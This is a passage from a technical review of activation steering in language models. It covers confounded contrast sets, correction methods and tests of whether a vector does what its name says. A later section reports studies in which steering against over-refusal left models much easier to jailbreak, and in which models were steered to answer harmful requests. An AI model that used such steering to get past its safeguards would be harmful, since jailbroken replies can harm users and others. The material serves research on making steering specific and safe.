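**Results.** Lu also computed vectors for correctness and self-judgement from the four cell means, as in the quality and question-type formulas. On the cells where the two properties disagree, the self-judgement vector ranked accepted answers above rejected ones with probability 0.57 to 0.93 when he transferred it between maths and films. The correctness vector ranked right answers above wrong ones with probability 0.17 to 0.44, worse than guessing. On new questions from the same subject, it beat chance in only one of eight cases, Llama 3.1 8B on maths. Estimates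 from within-question differences gave nearly the same results, so differences between questions don't explain them. Matching answers on length and controlling for the probability the model assigned them didn't remove the pattern either.

It may seem odd that a vector from a factorial design still follows the confound. The formulas separate the effects but don't make their directions perpendicular. The average difference between accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones is $2j - 2k$. Projecting this onto $k$ gives a positive number whenever

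$$\lVert j\rVert \cos\theta > \lVert k\rVert,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $j$ and $k$. If $j$ is three times as long as $k$, a cosine above one third is enough for the correctness vector to rank the answers by self-judgement.

A further analysis by Lu, which used all four cells and compared answers to the same question, fits this explanation. Scores on the correctness vector rose with correctness in all eight tests, but they rose more with self-judgement. The vector therefore contains some information about correctness, but self-judgement hides it when the two conflict. A factorial design can ensure that the vector is the average effect of correctness, but adding that vector may still push the model towards endorsing what it has written.

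The study doesn't include steering, so the effect on behaviour is unknown. It also covers only questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly and judged with confidence. Lu notes that the "Yes" may reflect commitment to an answer as well as a check of whether it is correct.

### Multiple-choice or free-text pairs

Multiple-choice pairs are more tightly controlled, but free-text pairs are closer to the answers the vector must later change. To see which matters more, Riedler and colleagues built both kinds from the same data for three vision-language models of about 8 billion parameters. They used a classifier to predict whether each question was ambiguous, adding the vector if so and subtracting it if not. They combined this with a prompt asking for the desired behaviour.

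When one layer was steered, the models handled 78.2% of questions appropriately with multiple-choice vectors and 70.9% with free-text vectors. When five layers were steered, they handled 77.0% and 71.6%. The prompt alone averaged about 62%. But the better format depended on the model. With five layers steered on AQuA, one of the two data sets, InternVL3.5 scored 86.5% with multiple-choice vectors and 64.5% with free-text vectors, while Molmo2 scored 74.7% and 87.7%.

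The comparison slightly favours multiple choice because the team chose the layers by testing multiple-choice vectors, then reused those layers for the free-text vectors, which might have worked better at others. But they tuned the steering strength separately for each format.

Free-text pairs also require a choice of token. Hundia and colleagues compared three options for five behaviours in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. A judge model scored how strongly the steered answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 1. The scores below are averages over the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, each at the layer that worked best on the validation questions. Unsteered answers averaged about 0.35.

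| Where the activations come from | Average score with steering |
|---|---|
| All tokens of the answer, averaged | 0.89 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.71 |
| Last token of the prompt, with the instruction present | 0.95 |

The vector from the end of the prompt scored highest, but it is also confounded. The two prompts share the same question and differ only in the instruction, so the vector may represent having received that instruction. That may be acceptable if the researcher only wants to produce the behaviour, but it is a problem if they want to detect sycophancy in a model that nobody told to be sycophantic.

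Hundia and colleagues also built multiple-choice vectors for the same behaviours, but tested them only on multiple-choice questions, so we can't tell from their results which format produces the better vector. In both formats, though, the layers with the highest discriminability were usually good places to steer. The best of the top three layers recovered a median of 97% of the possible improvement for multiple choice, and 90 to 100% for free text, depending on the token.

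For three of the five behaviours, the side of the midpoint on which a multiple-choice answer fell almost perfectly predicted whether it showed the behaviour, but it had almost no predictive value for sycophancy and survival instinct. This way of classifying individual answers didn't carry over to free text, where results varied widely between models, behaviours and tokens.

If the vector will steer free text, it makes sense to build it from free-text pairs whose answers are similar in length and tone, with a multiple-choice version for comparison. If only the free-text vector works, the cause may be a remaining difference in style between the paired answers, which multiple-choice letters would exclude, or the pairs' closer match to the format of the text being steered. Testing both vectors on free text with answer length held constant would help distinguish these explanations.

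### Choosing a reference set

Vectors for a single concept, such as "bread", often have no natural opposite. Researchers who study whether a model can notice a concept injected into its activations typically record the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for the same prompt with many other words. The other words form a reference set, which takes the place of the negative examples. With the word's activation written as $a(w)$ and the reference set as $R$, the vector is

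$$v_R(w) = a(w) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{u \in R} a(u).$$

Changing the reference set from $R$ to $R'$ changes the vector by the difference between the two averages. That difference is the same for every word, so an unusual reference set shifts all the concept vectors in the same direction.

If both sets are random samples of 100 words from the same population, the shift is typically only $\sqrt{2/100}$, or 14%, of a word's usual distance from the average, which leaves the old and new vectors with a cosine of about 0.99. Larger sets reduce it further. If the sets come from different populations, larger sets don't remove the shift. For example, subtracting the average of other foods from "bread" leaves what distinguishes bread from other foods, but subtracting the average of abstract nouns also leaves what foods have in common, so the steered model might talk about meals in general.

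How much the choice of reference set affects behaviour is still an open question. A researcher could build vectors for the same words from several reference sets that share no words, then compare the steered answers. If the answers differ, some of the effect comes from the reference set. If they agree, the sets may still share a property that affects every vector, such as containing only common English nouns, so at least one set should consist of a different kind of word.

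## Correcting a vector when the data are already unbalanced

A researcher who finds a confound after collecting the data may be unable to collect it again, for example because the ratings are too expensive to repeat or the model that wrote the answers is no longer available. Several methods can correct the vector using the recorded activations, but each needs extra information, such as the question type of every answer or a sample of other text.

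### Weighting the four cells equally

Suppose 90 of the good answers are to open-ended questions and 10 are to factual ones, with the counts reversed for the poor answers. The difference of means is $2q + 1.6t$. If every answer is labeled by question type, the quality formula from the factorial design gives $2q$ instead, because it weights the four cells equally.

The drawback is that the corrected vector is noisier. By the variance formula for the four cells, its noise variance is $0.056\,\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single activation. This is about 2.8 times the $0.020\,\sigma^2$ that four cells of 50 would give.

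The plain difference of means also has a noise variance of $0.020\,\sigma^2$, so the choice is between more noise and a confound. In the worked example, where $t$ has length 3, the confound adds an error of length 4.8. The extra noise would be larger than that only if answers typically lay more than about 25 units from their cell's average. For comparison, the two question types are only 6 units apart. Noise points in no particular direction, so it probably does less harm than a confound of the same length.

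Question type cancels even if the two types get unequal weights. If the good-minus-poor difference gets weight $w$ for open-ended questions and $1-w$ for factual ones, the result is $2q + 2(2w-1)m$, which contains no $t$. Equal weights also remove the interaction, $m$. If one question type has very few examples, giving more weight to the other reduces the noise, which can be worthwhile if the interaction is probably small.

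*How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) applies the same idea to speech recognition. To build a vector from the difference between two groups of speakers, it averages each speaker's recordings first and then averages the speakers, so speakers with many recordings don't dominate their group. This corrects for uneven numbers of recordings, but the two groups may still have spoken different sentences. The method doesn't match the sentences because few speech collections allow it.

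Equal weighting assumes that the answers in small cells are typical. Each of the 10 good factual answers has nine times the weight of each of the 90 good open-ended ones, so a few odd or mislabelled factual answers can noticeably change the vector.

### Projecting out the question type

If the researcher knows the direction of question type, they can remove it from the vector directly. With $\hat u$ as a vector of length one in that direction, the corrected vector is

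$$s' = s - (s\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u.$$

The subtraction leaves a vector at right angles to $\hat u$. Xenos and colleagues used this method as the oracle in their planted-topic experiment, where it restored the steering score.

The projection also removes any part of the quality direction that lies along $\hat u$. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.6, the projection leaves $\sqrt{1-0.6^2} = 0.8$ of the quality direction's length. A higher steering strength can make up for the lost length, but the result still has a cosine of only 0.8 with the original quality direction. This matters if the overlap is useful, for example because good answers and open-ended questions both involve giving reasons.

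The estimate of $\hat u$ must not contain quality. Subtracting the average of all factual answers from the average of all open-ended ones in the unbalanced set gives $2t + 1.6q$, because most of the open-ended answers are good. In the worked example, projecting out this direction leaves only a third of the quality component. The question-type formula for the four cells avoids the problem, but a researcher who has all four cells can weight them equally instead. Projection is more useful when $\hat u$ comes from a separate collection of questions.

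The direction to remove can also come from text that lacks the target property. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, built vectors for 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B, following an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 205,200 short stories covered the same 100 topics for every emotion, so topic was already balanced. The earlier study had still found that things unrelated to emotion affected its uncorrected vectors. To remove these influences, Hollowell found the principal components that explained half of the variance in activations on 500 emotionally neutral dialogues, and projected them out of every emotion vector. This removed 18% of the vectors' total variance.

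The method assumes that whatever varies most in neutral text is unrelated to the target. That is plausible for emotion, but ordinary answers vary in quality, so the main components of a general sample could include the quality direction. The neutral text for a quality vector should therefore vary in question type but not in quality. Hollowell didn't steer with the vectors, so the study doesn't show whether the projection improves behaviour. Even after the correction, at least 52% of the vectors activated most strongly in new text on a token with no conceptual content. Some of these peaks may be legitimate, since models can summarise the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks.

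Removing a single question-type direction may not be enough. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, cites earlier work in which removing one direction often left part of a concept behind. That work repeated the removal until a linear classifier could no longer detect the concept. *SwordBench* doesn't repeat the removal because concepts often overlap, so doing so can damage unrelated features. Repeated removal can damage a quality vector in the same way. If question type occupies three perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.4 with quality, removing all three leaves 72% of the quality direction's length.

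### Mean-centring

Some researchers have only examples of the target behaviour and no negative set. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, developed a method for this case. A model's activations don't spread evenly around zero but share a large offset. Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i,$$

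where $f$ is the behaviour's direction, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the example shows it, $b$ is the shared offset and $v_i$ is noise. Averaging the examples removes the noise but leaves $b$. They estimate $b$ as the average activation on a sample of the model's training data and subtract it.

The offset can hide the target almost completely. In GPT-2 XL, the team looked up which tokens best matched the average activations for fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories. Without centring, all three genres gave the same five tokens, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "magical", and sports gave "victorious" and "triumph". In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the team tested vectors for six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, average accuracy was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from two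 tasks, and centring didn't help at every layer.

Mean-centring doesn't remove a confound between two contrast sets. The difference of their means already cancels any offset they share. If the sets are the same size, subtracting their combined mean from the mean of the good answers gives exactly half the original vector, which still includes the effect of question type. Subtracting the mean of a separate reference set removes that effect only if the reference set has the same share of open-ended questions as the good answers. Its answers must also be worse on average, or the subtraction will cancel quality too.

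Centring each question type separately works. The researcher subtracts the average of all open-ended answers from each open-ended answer, does the same for the factual ones, and then takes the difference of means. In the 90/10 set, the result points in the same direction as the equally weighted vector but is 36% as long.

### Contrastive covariance steering

Xenos and colleagues developed a correction that needs no labels for the confound. It uses examples of several other classes, such as other concepts, to find out which directions are not specific to the target. The calculation has five steps:

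1. **Grand mean.** Average the activations in each class $c$ to get $\mu_c$, then average those class means to get $\mu_G$. Every class has equal weight, whatever its size. The target class $\tau$ has the displacement $\delta_\tau = \mu_\tau - \mu_G$.
2. **Scatter matrices.** For each class, compute
$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}(h_{c,i}-\mu_G)(h_{c,i}-\mu_G)^\top,$$
where $h_{c,i}$ is the activation for example $i$. For a direction $w$ of length one, $w^\top S_c w$ is the average squared distance of the class's examples from the grand mean along $w$. It is large if the examples are spread out along $w$ or if the whole class lies far from the grand mean.
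3. **Comparison.** Subtract the average scatter of the other classes, multiplied by a weight $r$:
$$A_\tau = S_\tau - r\,\overline{S}_{\text{other}}.$$
4. **Eigenvectors.** Find the $k$ perpendicular directions along which $A_\tau$ is largest. These are its leading eigenvectors, and they form the columns of a matrix $W$.
5. **Projection.** Keep only the part of the displacement that lies in those directions: $v = WW^\top\delta_\tau$.

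Suppose the target concept is fishing. Along the fishing direction, the average squared distance from the grand mean is 4 for the fishing examples and 1 for the other classes. Along a topic direction, it is 9 for both groups. With $r = 1$, and ignoring any correlation between the two directions, the topic direction scores $9 - 9 = 0$ and the fishing direction scores $4 - 1 = 3$, so the method keeps the fishing direction.

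This works only if the other classes also vary along the confound. If their average squared distance along the topic direction were 1, topic would score 8 and the method would rank it above fishing.

A contrast set with only good and poor answers is harder to correct. In the linear model, the good answers in the 90/10 set lie mostly at $t+q$, with a few at $-t+q$, relative to the centre. The poor answers are their mirror image, mostly at $-t-q$ with a few at $t-q$, so the two classes have identical scatter matrices and the subtraction with $r=1$ leaves only noise. The researcher would have to add other classes that vary in question type.

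#### Benchmark results

Xenos and colleagues compared their method with six other steering methods in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used four domains: truthful answers (TruthfulQA), 50 concepts from AxBench, the Big Five personality traits, and emotions such as anger. Their method scored highest among the steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and domain. The scores for Gemma are:

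| Domain (scale) | Unsteered | Instruction in the prompt | Difference of means | Best other steering method | Contrastive covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (0–100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 92.2 |
| AxBench (0–2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Personality (0–100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Emotion (0–100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 89.4 |

Across the three models, the method beat the strongest other steering method by 48 to 70% on AxBench and by 13 to 27% on emotions. But on personality in Llama, it scored 83.1 and Linear-AcT, which transforms activations at several layers, scored 82.9.

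A written instruction to incorporate the concept still worked best on AxBench. It scored between 0.97 and 1.05 in the three models, while the steering method scored 0.78 in Llama and 0.84 in Gemma. Steering scored higher than the instruction in the other three domains, though only slightly on personality in Qwen (86.3 against 85.8).

The method did well on TruthfulQA, even though that dataset contains only truthful and untruthful examples. Real classes therefore presumably differ in their internal spread in ways the linear model leaves out.

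Some of the advantage comes from tuning. The team chose $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept by cross-validation. With $k=32$ and $r=1$ throughout, the method still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations, but its AxBench score in Llama fell from 0.78 to 0.61. For every method, they also picked the steering strength that scored highest on the test prompts, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

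The AxBench lead also shrinks when answers must be fluent and relevant. Averaged over the three models, the method improved on the unsteered score by 404%, compared with 198% for Linear-AcT. When the judge's average ratings for fluency and relevance both had to reach 1.5 out of 2, the gains fell to 184% and 138%. Only 32 of the 50 concepts met that standard for every method.

#### Ablations and human ratings

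Xenos and colleagues applied the projection to two starting vectors on AxBench to see which steps mattered. The projection raised the score by 0.28 to 0.36 points when they started from the ordinary difference of means, and by 0.17 to 0.19 points when they started from the displacement from the grand mean. The grand-mean displacement with the projection applied scored highest in all three models.

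They also varied the number of other concepts. Adding 5 to 10 of them to the basic negative class clearly improved steering. The score peaked at 0.814 with 20 concepts, barely above 0.811 with 10, and fell with 50. The method therefore needs some variety in the other classes but not a large collection.

In a human study, 23 people who didn't know which method had produced each response rated 296 responses covering 10 concepts. They ranked the five methods in the same order as the judge model did, and both gave contrastive covariance steering an average of 1.01. No other method scored above 0.66. The raters preferred contrastive covariance steering's responses on 58 to 67% of the instructions it shared with each other method. It scored higher because its responses expressed the concept more strongly, though they were somewhat less fluent and relevant. Individual ratings were noisy, since 202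 of the responses had only one rater each, and when several people rated the same response, they gave the same concept score 55% of the time.

The team also tested conversations of 20 turns in Qwen3 8B. From the start to the end of the conversation, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the team's steering method and from 91% to 71% with an instruction in the system prompt. With the difference of means, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself. The comparison covered only five concepts and 30 conversations per method.

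None of the four domains tests an imbalance in question type between good and poor answers.

### Cleaning with sparse autoencoder features

Many of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in activations have a short text description. A researcher can read these and remove the features unrelated to the target. The confound doesn't need a label in advance, but it has to appear as a recognisable feature.

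Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, tested this in Llama 3 8B with only 50 multiple-choice pairs for each of five behaviours. They listed the features that were more active on the positive answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge from each feature's description whether it was relevant. On average, 104 features were irrelevant and about 8 were relevant. For a preference for immediate rewards, the relevant features included "urgency and limited time", and the irrelevant ones included numeric values and expressions of gratitude. The team combined the irrelevant features into one vector, subtracted it from the steering vector, and then added other features whose descriptions resembled the relevant ones.

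| Vector | Average success rate over five behaviours |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.6% |
| Difference of means | 45.6% |
| After removing irrelevant features | 49.2% |
| After adding relevant features | 52.8% |
| After both | 56.4% |

Removing features, the step that could correct a confound, raised the success rate by only 3.6 percentage points. With 50 test questions per behaviour, that is 9 more successes out of 250. The team also tuned the strength of each component separately for each behaviour, and for corrigibility the full method's success rate ranged from 86% to 98% depending on the strengths, so tuning may account for part of the improvement.

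The subtraction may also remove too much. Wang and colleagues weight each irrelevant feature by its average activation on the positive answers. If a feature is almost as active on the negative answers, the difference of means has already cancelled most of it, but the feature still gets a large weight. Weighting each feature by the difference between its average activations on the two sets would avoid this.

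*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) describes a related method that keeps only the most important features. To test whether the discarded features do harm, its experiment amplified them by factors of 20 to 100 for three concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering generally became less successful but in some cases hardly changed, possibly because a concept can be spread over several features, some of which were discarded. The result doesn't show how much harm the discarded features do at their normal strength.

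A feature's description can also be a poor guide to whether removing it will help. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which removing seemingly irrelevant features sometimes improved steering, but apparently not always. A feature for weighing several perspectives, for instance, might indicate both an opinion question and a good answer to one. Sparse autoencoders also represent an activation as a sum of features in positive amounts, whereas a steering vector can contain a negative amount of a feature, so it is safer to decompose the activations of the two sets separately and subtract the results, as Wang and colleagues do.

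### When a cell is empty

None of these methods can recover the quality direction from the contrast set alone if every good answer is to an open-ended question and every poor one is to a factual question. Equal weighting needs an average for each combination of question type and quality, and two of the four have no examples. Estimating the question-type direction from the same answers gives $2t + 2q$, the steering vector itself, so projecting it out leaves nothing. Mean-centring only halves the vector, and the good and poor answers again have mirror-image scatter in the linear model. Sparse autoencoder descriptions might identify some question-type features, but the set has no examples to confirm whether the remaining features represent quality.

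A question-type direction estimated from other data can help, because those data provide the comparison missing from the unbalanced set. Projecting this direction out of the vector leaves the part of $2q$ at right angles to question type. This assumes that question type has the same direction in both datasets and that quality doesn't vary with question type in the other data.

A single empty cell is less serious. If there are no poor answers to open-ended questions, the researcher can subtract poor factual answers from good factual ones. This gives $2(q-m)$, a quality vector for factual questions that may not work on open-ended ones.

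The entailment task in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* leaves few options for correction. To cancel the effect of the output label, Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the correct and incorrect answers across the two true labels, so that each output label appears equally often in both groups. But Llama 3.2 1B got only about 30 of the 11,427 entailments wrong and no contradictions right, so they could not balance the data without changing the prompt to produce correct answers. They also tried replacing the label words with "A" and "B" or "Yes" and "No", but the vectors still followed the labels. Another suggestion is to project out the label direction, which can be computed from the model's output vectors without the missing answers. This would remove the direct push towards a label, but the remaining vector could still reflect other differences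 between the two groups.

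## Testing whether the finished vector does what its name says

Researchers usually test whether projection onto a new vector separates the good answers from the poor ones, and whether adding the vector raises the target score. A vector that contains only the confound can pass both tests.

If 90% of the good answers and 10% of the poor ones belong to open-ended questions, question type alone is enough to classify 90% of the answers correctly. Testing on held-out answers doesn't expose the problem, because they have the same imbalance. Steering along question type can also raise the target score, even if the vector has no quality component. To find out what produced the gain, we need tests in which the confound and the target property predict different results.

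### Random vectors of the same length

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can change its answers. To find out how much of a steering vector's effect comes from its size alone, the researcher adds a random vector of the same length at the same layer, tokens and strength. The difference between the two effects is the contribution of the steering vector's direction.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, compared each steering vector with five random ones. The estimated effect under the original answer format stayed within about 3% of its average whichever of the five they used. But five is too few to show significance by ranking alone, because a vector with no special effect would rank first among the six by chance one time in six. With 19 random vectors, that probability falls to 5%.

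Random vectors often have almost no effect. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found that a random direction moved a judge's ratings by about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Their steering vectors typically moved ratings of behaviours they weren't meant to affect by 0.20 to 0.25 points, counting only statistically significant effects. The random control covered only six cases and one seed.

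This makes the test easy to pass. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so it has little overlap with the directions that the model uses. A vector that encoded only question type would easily beat a random vector, as the vector that pushed towards a label did in the entailment task.

### The same question under different answer letters

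Gao and colleagues tested whether a multiple-choice vector follows the meaning of the answer or its letter. They used NormBank, which labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. Their prompt assigned A to taboo, B to normal and C to expected. They built vectors from matched pairs of situations, pointing from taboo to normal, from taboo to expected and from normal to expected. For Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, they used the last token before the answer at a layer three-quarters of the way through the model.

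They then kept each vector fixed and changed what the letters stood for. Under the original letters, the vector from taboo to expected also points from A to C. Suppose the test prompt now lists A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A vector that follows meaning should raise the score of A relative to B, and one that follows letters should still raise C relative to A. With $\Delta s$ as the change that steering makes to a letter's log-probability, the two effects are

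$$\text{meaning} = \Delta s(A) - \Delta s(B), \qquad \text{letter} = \Delta s(C) - \Delta s(A).$$

Both measures come from the same steered and unsteered runs. They are equal under the original letters, so a test that reuses the contrast set's format can't distinguish them. The averages below cover the four models and three vectors, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

| What A / B / C stand for | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
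|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The letter effect kept at least 65% of its original size. The meaning effect averaged 0.3 over the five new assignments, about 6% of its original size. Some of the gap comes from the arithmetic, because when two labels trade letters, the two effects are exact opposites for the vector between those labels. Leaving out that vector didn't change the result.

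C was always the third option in these prompts, so the vector might have followed the row rather than the letter. Gao and colleagues therefore crossed the six letter assignments with six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), giving 108 conditions. In every model, the vector followed the symbol's place in its set (third for C, Z and 3) more than the row. It also followed that place more than the meaning in Llama (0.56 against 0.08), Mistral (2.02 against 0.35) and Gemma (1.35 against 0.53), but in Qwen meaning had the larger effect (2.20 against 1.55).

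The effect was much weaker with new symbols. In Gemma, the effect was 3.36 with A/B/C, 0.28 with X/Y/Z and 0.42 with 1/2/3, so most of what the vector had captured there was tied to the letters A, B and C rather than to a general notion of the third option.

With vectors of equal length, meaning had a slightly larger effect than the letter halfway through the models' layers, but the letter had the larger effect from about 60% of the way through. The team also built vectors at the end of the situation, before the model had read the options. This cut the letter effect from 0.218 to 0.004 in probability, but it also cut the meaning effect from 0.017 to 0.007, so removing the confound also removed most of the vector's ability to steer.

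Nearly all of the letter effect came from the 4 to 16 directions per model to which the scores of the letters were most sensitive. The part of the vector along these directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing that part didn't reveal a vector for meaning, since the remainder had a meaning effect of only 0.006.

Averaging vectors built under all six letter assignments worked better. This balanced vector followed meaning more than letters in three of the four models, and in Mistral it only slightly favoured letters. Balancing reduced the vector's effect under the original letters from 4.62 to 1.26 but raised it from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model answered with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", so a researcher who tested only the original format would have kept the worse vector.

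With either version, the model did 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points worse than with random vectors at telling which of two matched situations was more acceptable. This is unsurprising, because a constant vector pushes the model towards "expected" for both the engineer and the chef.

The letter effect isn't always larger than the meaning effect. On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, it was larger in three models but smaller in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, ok or good, meaning had the larger effect on average under all five new assignments. Gao and colleagues built the Social Chemistry vectors at earlier layers in three of the models, which may explain part of the difference, because the letter effect appears in late layers.

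A vector that follows the meaning of a multiple-choice answer can also fail to affect free text. In Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat, the team confirmed that Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector raises the multiple-choice score but not the free-text rating, while their sycophancy vector does the reverse. Swapping the answer letters barely changed the refusal vector's multiple-choice effect, so the letters don't explain the gap.

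### Construct and discriminant checks

A vector can accidentally change more than letters. Ong and colleagues use two checks that apply to any behaviour a judge can rate. The construct check tests whether steering a behaviour changes its rating. The discriminant check requires that change to be at least 1.5 times the largest change in any other behaviour's rating. Ong and colleagues used these checks to choose test prompts, but they could also be used to screen vectors.

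The worked example, in which $t$ has length 3, $q$ has length 1, and quality falls by 0.5 for each unit along $t$, shows how strict a ratio of 1.5 would be. Suppose a judge also rates how open-ended an answer is, and this rating rises by 1 for each unit along $t$. A vector from a set with a gap $p-r$ of one-sixth, roughly a 58/42 split, changes quality 1.5 times as much as open-endedness. It would barely pass, although its movement along question type cancels a quarter of its effect on quality. With a 70/30 split, open-endedness changes more than quality and the vector clearly fails. The check therefore catches serious confounds but misses moderate ones, and the result depends on how the two rating scales compare.

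#### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues measured side effects on a much larger scale in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They built vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and asking for clarification. They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge model rated every answer on all 67 behaviours. For each pair of steered and rated behaviours, they fitted a line on each prompt relating the rating to the strength. They averaged the slopes across prompts and multiplied the average by the range of strengths that left the text coherent. This gave one entry in a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each rated one. Each matrix required about 128,000 answers.

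For 22% to 30% of the behaviours, no vector built for the behaviour reliably changed its rating. The vectors that did change their own behaviour's rating also significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, a vector for explaining policies raised the rating for initiative by 1.09 points.

In all three models, a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side-effect matrix, and it mostly separated elaborate answers from terse ones. Length explained at most 19% of the side effects. This matters for a quality vector because a judge who likes thorough answers will give a higher score to any vector that makes the model's answers more elaborate.

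Comparing the vector's direction with the directions of other behaviours takes less work than steering with it, but predicts side effects poorly. Cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23% of the variation in the matrix. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric and side effects aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A low cosine similarity with the refusal vector also did not indicate that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

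The team's own forecast works better. It uses unsteered text to estimate how steering at one layer will show up a few layers later, and from that it predicts the change in each behaviour. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. That accuracy could help a researcher choose which side effects to measure first, but it is too low to replace measuring them.

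The matrix also depends on the judge. A second judge model ranked answers very similarly, but when a researcher rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the scores, the ratings met the team's threshold for agreement on only four.

### Specificity

Many steering studies do look for side effects, but mostly in places where they are unlikely to appear. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the question of whether a vector changes only its target into three parts:

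- **General capability:** whether the model still writes fluently and does as well on unrelated tests.
- **Related properties:** whether behaviours close to the target stay as they were.
- **Robustness:** whether those related behaviours also hold up on unusual or adversarial inputs.

They tested five steering methods for reducing over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related property was refusing requests that really are harmful. For robustness, they put 25 jailbreaks (texts written to get around a model's safeguards) in front of 100 harmful requests. A separate model scored how safe the replies were. The results for the difference of means are:

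| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

General knowledge, arithmetic, fluency and safety on plain harmful requests mostly stayed about the same. With a jailbreak, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. One of these methods projects the direction for genuine refusal out of the vector, and safety still fell by 25 points when it was used on Llama 3.1 8B.

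Goyal and Daumé's explanation is that a jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request much like a harmless one. In a plot of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless requests, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests also encourages it to answer the jailbroken ones.

The contrast set may also have contributed to the damage, because the mix of question types differed between its two sides. The negative examples were all refusals of borderline requests, which look dangerous but are harmless. The positive examples included answers to borderline requests, but also answers to ordinary harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones. Testing a vector built from the same borderline requests on both sides would show how much of the damage came from this difference.

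They found the same pattern when they steered models to trust a passage that contradicts what the models learned in training. The steered models followed the passage more often and still answered correctly when there was no passage, but irrelevant passages also misled them more often. A vector named "faithfulness" may partly represent using whatever text is in the prompt. A reader had a similar suspicion about the early sycophancy vector.

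#### Side effects across safety tests

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, cast a wider net. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer harmful requests, make fewer things up or show less bias, and measured the effect on 17 data sets in seven areas. They summarise side effects with a number they call entanglement, the root mean square of the changes outside the target area:

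$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on data set $d$. Squaring makes improvements count as side effects too, and gives one large change more weight than several small ones.

Reasoning hardly changed, and entanglement was below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, changed most, along with moral and political judgements. Steering studies most often report reasoning and knowledge tests, so a vector can look harmless on those tests even if it has changed how the model treats its users.

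The side effects also differed between models. Steering against answers that contradict the given text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Testing for side effects in one model therefore doesn't replace testing for them in another.

Siu and colleagues also tried adding the vector only when the prompt resembled those it was meant for. For harmful requests, this reduced the side effects without weakening the intended effect. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions for the method to distinguish them.

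### Steering both kinds of question

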